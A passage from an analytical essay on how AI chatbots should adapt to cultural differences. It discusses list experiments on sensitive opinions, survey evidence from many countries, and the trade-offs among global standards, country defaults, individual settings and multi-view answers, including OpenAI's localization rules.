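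Larger or more representative samples don't solve this problem, because frightened respondents could still lie. Preference datasets have the same weakness. A user in China who chooses a chatbot's evasive answer about Tiananmen may not want the frank one in her chat history, but a model trained on her choice would learn that she likes evasion.

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without individually admitting to it. Researchers randomly split a sample in two. One half sees four harmless statements, such as "A chatbot should be able to translate a letter." The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "A chatbot should refuse to criticize the president." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

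Suppose people agree with an average of 2.10 statements on the short list and 2.65 on the long one. Random assignment should make the two halves alike, so the difference of 0.55 comes from the added statement, and about 55% of people agree with it. If 80% agree when asked directly, direct questions overstate support for protecting the president by about 25 points.

The method has several weaknesses:

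- **It is imprecise.** If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each half has 500 people, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. A direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of 2.5 points.
- **It doesn't always hide the answer.** A person who agrees with all five statements reveals the sensitive view by saying "five", and a person who rejects all five reveals that by saying "zero". Frightened people may then change their count.
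- **Careless answers distort it.** People who pick a number at random average 2.0 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, so they look as if half of them hold the sensitive view. This pulls every estimate toward 50%.
- **The added statement can affect the rest.** A mention of the president may make people nervous enough to lower their whole count.
- **It cannot identify individuals.** Researchers learn how common a view is in a group but not who holds it, so comparing the young with the old requires a much larger sample.

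### The Russian result

Skaaning and Krishnarajan used a list experiment to estimate how many people consider it very important to be able to criticize the government. In all 33 countries, the estimate was lower than when people were asked directly, by 3 to 32 percentage points. Russia, India, France, Tunisia and Japan had some of the largest gaps.

On balance, Russians appear to have exaggerated their support for the right to criticize the government, whereas fear of the state should have made them play it down. Fear is also an unlikely explanation for the results in France and Japan. People may call the right very important because free speech sounds admirable, even if they rarely think about it. Skaaning and Krishnarajan suggest that many people do not care much about this right, and that some want limits because they support the current government or dislike public quarrels.

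Another Pew Research Center survey, *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally*, is consistent with support being broad but not very strong. Across 35 countries, a median of 59% called it very important that people can say what they want without censorship. In Skaaning and Krishnarajan's survey, which also counted people who called it just important, the median was 94%.

Some Russians may still have hidden their support for criticism out of fear. The experiment measures only the difference between the share of people who pretended to support criticism and the share who hid their support. A gap of 25 points could mean that 25% pretended and nobody hid their support, or that 35% pretended and 10% hid it.

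The method may also have produced part of the gap, since a fault that lowers every list count would make respondents in all 33 countries appear to exaggerate. But the list did not lower every Russian figure. In the same survey's list experiment on allowing criticism of one's own religion, the Russian figure rose 36 points, from 29% to about 65%. Careless answers cannot fully explain this rise, because they pull estimates toward 50% and not beyond it.

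As a rough check, we can subtract the survey's largest gap, 32 points, from the share in each country who said directly that people should be able to criticize the government's policies. Russian support would fall from 85% to 53%, still a majority, but Turkish support would fall from 78% to 46% and Egyptian support from 76% to 44%. The right correction could be much smaller, because the list experiment asked about importance rather than permission.

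All these figures come from online panels, and the Russian ones date from February 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russians may now be more afraid to answer or think differently about criticizing a government at war.

Neither round of the survey covered China, and the scenarios in Ge and colleagues' study of Chinese participants did not involve political leaders. The Russian result cannot substitute for a Chinese one because the two countries differ too much in their history and in how they control information.

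Some evidence suggests that people under authoritarian rule want to be allowed to criticize their governments, but there is almost none on whether they want chatbots to do so. The evidence doesn't support a government's claim that its public wants chatbots to protect leaders from criticism, or a company's claim that the same public secretly wants chatbots to criticize leaders bluntly.

### Questions that would reveal more

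A survey could separate the three demands by describing a situation for each and offering several replies:

| Demand | Situation | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Use official sources | A user asks about inflation, and outside economists dispute the official figure | Give the official figure, the outside estimate, or both |
| Follow national law | The law forbids a truthful answer | Withhold the answer and say why, withhold it without saying why, or give it anyway |
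| Refuse to criticize leaders | A user asks for a leader's worst failures | List them, list them with the leader's defense, or refuse |

Researchers could randomly vary whether the leader in the last question is the respondent's own or a foreign one. People who want the chatbot to refuse in both cases may just dislike harsh political talk, but wanting it to refuse only for their own leader is closer to deference. In democracies, researchers could also compare people who voted for the leader with people who did not.

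In countries where people may be afraid to answer openly, the last question should also be asked as a list experiment. The short list should include an extra statement that nobody believes, so that both lists are the same length and length could not explain a difference between them. The harmless statements would protect more respondents if few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. If the counts again had a standard deviation of 1, surveying about 6,000 people in a country would reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

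Researchers would also need to find out whether people believed their answers were private. They could ask directly, although frightened people might lie about that too. They could also compare answers to a survey from a local firm with answers to one from a foreign university. In some countries, even taking part in a survey about the president could put people at risk. A list experiment would not remove that risk, because it conceals only which statements people agreed with.

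## One global model, country defaults or individual settings

A company can't hold back its chatbot until someone has run better surveys. Whatever it releases will treat users in different countries alike or differently, and it has four main ways of deciding which. Suppose a graduate asks how much of her first salary she should give her parents:

| Option | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| One standard | Give every user the same advice, such as to build up some savings first |
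| Country defaults | Assume in some countries, but not in others, that she will support her parents |
| Individual steerability | Follow what she has told it, such as that family comes first, within limits the company sets |
| Several views | Explain how people who see this as a duty and people who see it as a choice would each decide |

A company can also combine the options, for instance by setting a default for each country and letting users change it.

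### One standard for everyone

The main attraction of a single standard is equal treatment. A nurse in Lahore and a nurse in Lyon would get the same warning about mixing two drugs. Outsiders could check the standard by asking the same question from ten countries and comparing the answers. A company without country-specific settings might also find it easier to refuse a government that asked for a change.

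Where publics agree, a single standard requires little compromise from users. Participants in Meta and Stanford's 2023 forum agreed on disclosure, and Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports strong preferences across cultures for transparency, explanation and recourse, meaning a way to challenge an AI system's decisions. It also reports that other preferences differ by region and culture. It lists over 10,000 participants in six dialogues in 2025, whereas the project's other report lists just over 6,000 in seven, so the number of participants is unclear.

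A single standard still has to reflect some values, and AI models' usual answers lean toward secular and self-expression values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gave the everyday prompts from its survey of 15,000 people to 21 models, 20 times each. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the balanced one that survey participants had seen, judging whether it was more traditional or more secular and whether it leaned toward survival or self-expression. On answers the researchers had already labeled, GPT-4o's judgments matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time. When the models wrote in English, almost all their scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

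The researchers calculate that these scores match only 41% of people's preference scores. They counted anyone who scored at or above the lowest model score on each dimension as a match, so someone far more secular than any model can still count.

The 41% figure is less reliable than the finding that models resemble one another. Each person's score is based on only a few choices and excludes any time they chose the default, which was a model's ordinary answer. If people had chosen at random three times on each dimension, and the lowest model scores were at or slightly below "balanced", about 40% of people would have matched. The figure therefore doesn't show that models fail the other 59%. But the models' lean doesn't depend on the human scores, and a company that makes one model's usual behavior its global standard would adopt that lean too.

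The models also behave differently across languages. Their lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. An Indian user who switches from English to Hindi might get more traditional advice even though nobody at the company chose that. A company that promises one standard would have to test its model in every language it supports.

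A company could try to set a single global standard in the middle of world opinion, but it would have to decide whom to count. If it weighted each person equally, the average would depend heavily on India and China. If it weighted each country equally, Estonia would count as much as India. An average of the company's own users would depend on where it had already sold its product.

### Country defaults

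Country defaults matter most to people who never change a setting, which is probably most people. The company usually knows roughly where a new user is before she has told the chatbot anything about herself, so the chatbot can give her the right emergency number, a polite form of address and the tax rules that apply to her. The Kenyan father who did not want a foreign company to give his son moral advice could also argue that a country's public should have some say in what a chatbot assumes about its families.

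A design can also suit one country better than another. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Japan and Nigeria. Humanlike design led people to see the AI as more human, but its effects on engagement and trust varied. The researchers had planned to include China but dropped it because API access to the AI model was blocked there, so a global standard may not reach every country.

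Participants in the 2024 forum in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey seemed to want something like country defaults. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported AI agents tailored to a culture or region more than standardized ones. Neither Meta's summary nor the one from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives percentages for this result, so readers can't tell from them how large the lead was or how it varied among the five countries.

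The result is better evidence against a single standard than for country defaults. Participants compared tailored agents with standardized ones, and an agent tailored to a culture or region might know the difference between a Tamil wedding and a Punjabi one, which a single default for India would not. Meta goes on to describe a future in which AI is "more tailored to the needs of the individual", but people who prefer an agent that knows their culture may not want it to study them personally.

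The 2023 forum's discussions suggest that people want a mixture of international and local perspectives. Brazilians stood out for insisting that chatbots use local perspectives, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. Some participants wanted international sources for widely accepted matters such as human rights, with local perspectives added for nuance. One Spaniard wanted information mainly from international organizations but "adapted to the local level". Many groups treated human rights as a baseline but struggled with how far ideas depend on culture.

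### Individual settings within limits

The industry-wide forum of November 2025 came closer to testing country defaults against individual settings. Its 503 participants in India and the United States again preferred culturally tailored agents, but wanted the agents to ask users about their norms rather than assume them, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. A country default assumes a user's norms from their location, so this result counts against country defaults, at least in those two countries.

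About 12% of PRISM's participants asked for customization when they described how a model should behave, and about 1% rejected personalization, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale. Most people didn't mention the subject in their short answers, so the figures don't show that a majority wants personalization. Participants often distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request. For example, someone might want a chatbot never to swear unless a user asks for a rude limerick, and a single global rule on swearing would get one of those cases wrong.

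Participants in the 2024 forum also preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than leave this to a default setting or be asked only once, according to CDDRL. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that in a deliberative poll there on similar subjects, approval for letting users select and update their data settings rose by 17.9%, more than for any other proposal. Only 271 people completed the survey after deliberation. They largely supported personalization but were more cautious about humanlike interactions and relationships.

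OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends user control on principle. It argues that the company should not train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The argument is strongest where a choice mainly affects the user, such as how much of her salary the graduate gives her parents, and weaker where the user wants help deceiving someone else.

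Most proposals for individual settings therefore include limits. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adapt a model to their liking as long as they don't break certain rules or values of the community. Part of the disagreement then shifts to what the bounds should be and which community should set them.

Users may not need a menu of settings to change how a chatbot behaves. *Rethinking AI cultural alignment* (2025) shows in a case study of GPT-4o that how well a model fits a culture depends on how people structure their interactions with it. It proposes finding out which cultural values matter most for each system, then letting users shape how the system follows them. This would suit the graduate, who could mention that her parents paid for her degree, but it would help less with users who don't realize that the chatbot could answer differently.

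### Answers that set out several views

A chatbot can avoid guessing what a user believes by describing more than one view and letting her choose. It needs no personal data to do this, and she may learn how her neighbors think.

Models rarely offer such variety unless asked. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a set of four ordinary answers from the same model included an answer with traditional values 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write all four answers at once and have them "represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the request named neither kind of value.

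The researchers wanted varied answers mainly for training, because people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. Models adapted with any of four common methods followed each of the four kinds of values better when the researchers used the more varied answers. Varied answers from one model worked substantially better than ordinary answers from all 21 models. A company that wants steerable models would therefore need this variety even if its users only ever saw one answer at a time.

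Showing users a range of views has drawbacks. A set of answers still lacked a traditional one 40% of the time, so some readers would read four views without finding their own. A devout user may dislike seeing her church's teaching listed as one opinion among several. People in a hurry may want advice rather than a list of views. An agent that has to transfer money to the graduate's parents can send only one amount.

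### Comparing the misfit

One way to compare the options is by the misfit each leaves, meaning the average squared difference between how people want a chatbot to behave and how it behaves. If people rate how warm they want it to be from 0 to 10, the best single default is the world average, which leaves misfit equal to the whole variance in ratings. Using each country's average instead removes the variance between countries but leaves the variance within them.

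The table shows the results for between-country shares of 5% and 35%. The 5% share is near the top of the range in the 2023 forum, and the 35% share is slightly above the largest found in other studies, which was 33%. That figure was found both for disapproval of homosexuality in 25 countries and for how active Chinese and American participants wanted AI to be.

| Option | Misfit left if the share is 5% | Misfit left if the share is 35% |
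|---|---|---|
| One default | 100% | 100% |
| Country defaults | 95% | 65% |
| One default, with settings that a random fifth of users get exactly right | 80% | 80% |
| Country defaults, with the same settings | 76% | 52% |
| Two views for everyone | 36% | 36% |
| Three views for everyone | 19% | 19% |

Individual settings leave less misfit than country defaults when the proportion of users who set them correctly is larger than the between-country share. If that share is 5%, more than one user in 20 would have to get the settings right, and if it is 35%, more than one in three would, which is a high rate for a settings menu. Country defaults are therefore most useful on subjects where countries differ sharply and few people state what they want.

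People whom the default suits worst have the most reason to change their settings, so those who do may not be a random group. If preferences form a bell curve, the 10% of people farthest from the world average account for 44% of all misfit. If they alone found the right setting, that would remove more misfit than country defaults do, even at a share of 35%. But these people might also give up on the chatbot on the first day.

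The last two rows show the best possible results for answers that set out several views. They assume that preferences form a bell curve, that the company picks the views that best cover the range of preferences, and that each reader uses the closest view and doesn't mind the others. These assumptions are generous. A reader who wants a cold chatbot can't simply ignore the warm half of its answer. The figures are more realistic for advice, where the graduate can read about both duty and choice and use whichever view fits her.

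### The cost of learning what someone wants

Instead of asking users to choose settings, a company could learn their preferences from their choices among answers. But those choices also depend on length, wording and mood, so a few of them are a poor guide. Suppose that, within a country, any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If the company based someone's settings only on their first three choices, it would leave about a third more misfit than using the country default.

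It would do better to start from an average and move toward the person's own choices as they accumulate. These are the results if it does so in the best possible way, starting from either the world average or the country's:

| Choices seen | 5% share, from the world average | 5% share, from the country average | 35% share, from the world average | 35% share, from the country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
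| 0 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 65% |
| 3 | 56% | 54% | 46% | 37% |
| 10 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 19% |

Knowing the country helps mainly at the start, and mainly when the share is large. After ten choices, it removes only one or two more points. A country default could therefore be a first guess that the chatbot soon drops.

Collecting ten choices from a user is harder than it sounds, because choices about warmth are weak evidence of how someone wants a chatbot to discuss abortion. A company would need separate evidence for each kind of norm, and many users never ask about most of them. The evidence is also personal data, and in some countries a record that someone keeps choosing secular answers about marriage could endanger them if the police obtained it. In the 2023 forum, large majorities accepted the use of past conversations only when users knew about it, so learning users' preferences in secret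 would break one of the most widely supported norms.

### What the misfit figures leave out

A change that reduces the average misfit can increase it for a minority. Suppose a global default discusses homosexuality with an acceptance level of 5 out of 10, while the average person in one country wants 2 and gay users there want 9. Changing that country's default to 2 would raise gay users' misfit, measured as the squared gap, from 16 to 49, but the total would fall because they are few. The calculation also gives misses of the same size equal weight, whether they affect someone who needs to know how to stay safe or someone who finds a sentence distasteful.

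Country defaults also make it easier for governments to demand restrictions, because once a company has a setting for how its chatbot discusses a country's leaders, it can't easily tell an official that a stricter one is technically impossible. Not having such settings protects a company only partly, since the Indian government still got Google to restrict what Gemini said about Modi. But country settings can also confine a restriction to the country that demands it, whereas DeepSeek's limits on discussing Taiwan and Tiananmen also affect users in the West.

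A company that lets users choose their own settings assumes they can judge what is good for them, which children can't always do. A lonely 13-year-old might tell a chatbot to act like a girlfriend who never wants him to log off. If it did, his misfit would be zero, because the chatbot would be behaving as he asked. Most participants in the Global Dialogues wanted AI to discourage children's emotional attachment, so the company should not let children turn off protections against it. The company would then need a way to tell which users are children, which may mean collecting more data about everyone.

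A father in one country may want to choose how a chatbot talks to his daughter about sex, while a father in another would leave that to her school. A parental setting would serve both, but it could also prevent a teenager from getting advice about abuse at home.

On questions of fact, companies should not try to reduce the misfit between a chatbot's answers and what people want to hear. Some people would like to hear that their country never lost a certain battle or that a vaccine is useless. If a chatbot gave each country or user the preferred version, two colleagues who asked it to settle an argument could both come away convinced that they were right. Listing several views can do similar harm by presenting a discredited claim as equal to a well-supported one. A company can adapt the order and language in which its chatbot presents facts, but users need the same facts to argue with each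 other.

### OpenAI's rules on localization

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of October 27, 2025) combines several of the options. It ranks its principles and calls the lower-ranking ones guidelines. Under its rules, customization, personalization and localization should never override any principle ranked above a guideline, except where localization is needed to comply with the law. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes to a model's behavior, including those due to local laws, especially where they could affect fundamental human rights.

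OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a locally relevant AI as one that speaks local languages with local accents, respects local laws and reflects cultural norms and values. It allows localization to change a model's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts it gives. If a law forces the model to leave something out, the model should tell the user.

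In effect, these rules set one minimum standard for the most important matters and leave other choices to countries and individuals. This fits most of what people said in the forums, but two large difficulties remain.

The exception for legal compliance is the larger one. If a law forbids a truthful answer about a leader, OpenAI's rules allow the model to withhold it. Telling the user that the answer was withheld helps, because she then knows to look elsewhere and won't assume there is no evidence. But she still doesn't get the answer, and a government could forbid that disclosure too.

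The line between tone and substance is also hard to draw. If a 15-year-old boy asks whether it is wrong to be gay, a gentler tone in one country is clearly allowed. Adding that his religion forbids it might count as local context, a change in the balance of the answer, or both. A company that wants to reflect cultural values will eventually have to change the substance of its answers, because values are not only a matter of tone.

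OpenAI makes these commitments for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. They would not by themselves bind a ministry or telephone company that built a national chatbot on OpenAI's models. The same is true of OpenAI's promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, which are the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. Someone using such a national chatbot might reasonably but mistakenly assume that it follows OpenAI's rules.

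### Which option fits which norm

No single option is best for everything a chatbot does. How well each one fits depends on how far countries differ, who bears the cost of a bad answer, and whether the user can be expected to say what she wants:

| Kind of norm | Best option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is an AI, not inventing facts, using personal data only with permission, refusing to help with serious harm | One standard | Broad support where researchers have asked, and a user who is deceived can't correct the setting |
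| Established facts and advice on urgent dangers | One standard, with local details such as emergency numbers | People need the same facts wherever they are |
| Language, forms of address, holidays, tax rules | Country or language defaults that users can change | Location is a good guide, and mistakes cost little |
| Warmth, humor, initiative, how often to mention religion | Individual settings, with a country default as a first guess where countries differ a lot | People in the same country want different things, and the choice mostly affects the user |
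| Divorce, sexuality, abortion, duties to parents, contested politics | Several views, with individual settings for how much of each to include | A country default would put the majority's view in front of people who may be harmed by it |
| Protection of children | One minimum standard, with some choices for parents | A child's own settings can't be the only safeguard |

Some norms belong in more than one row. Individual settings would work well for most adults in deciding how humanlike a chatbot should be, which seems to be a matter of taste. But the effects on trust seem to differ by country, a child may be unable to resist a very human voice, and no setting should let the chatbot hide that it is a machine. A company would have to decide on the voice, the warmth and the disclosure separately.

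A chatbot that followed this table would answer the graduate in her own language and use her country's tax rules. It would describe both the view that children owe their parents support and the view that they may choose whether to give it. If she had said that family comes first, it would spend more time on how to afford the support. It would not invent a figure for what most graduates give. If she asked it to stop listing views and tell her what to do, it could name an amount based on what she had told it or decline to decide for her. Some PRISM participants wanted chatbots to leave decisions to people, but it is unclear whether they would still want that after asking for a decision.
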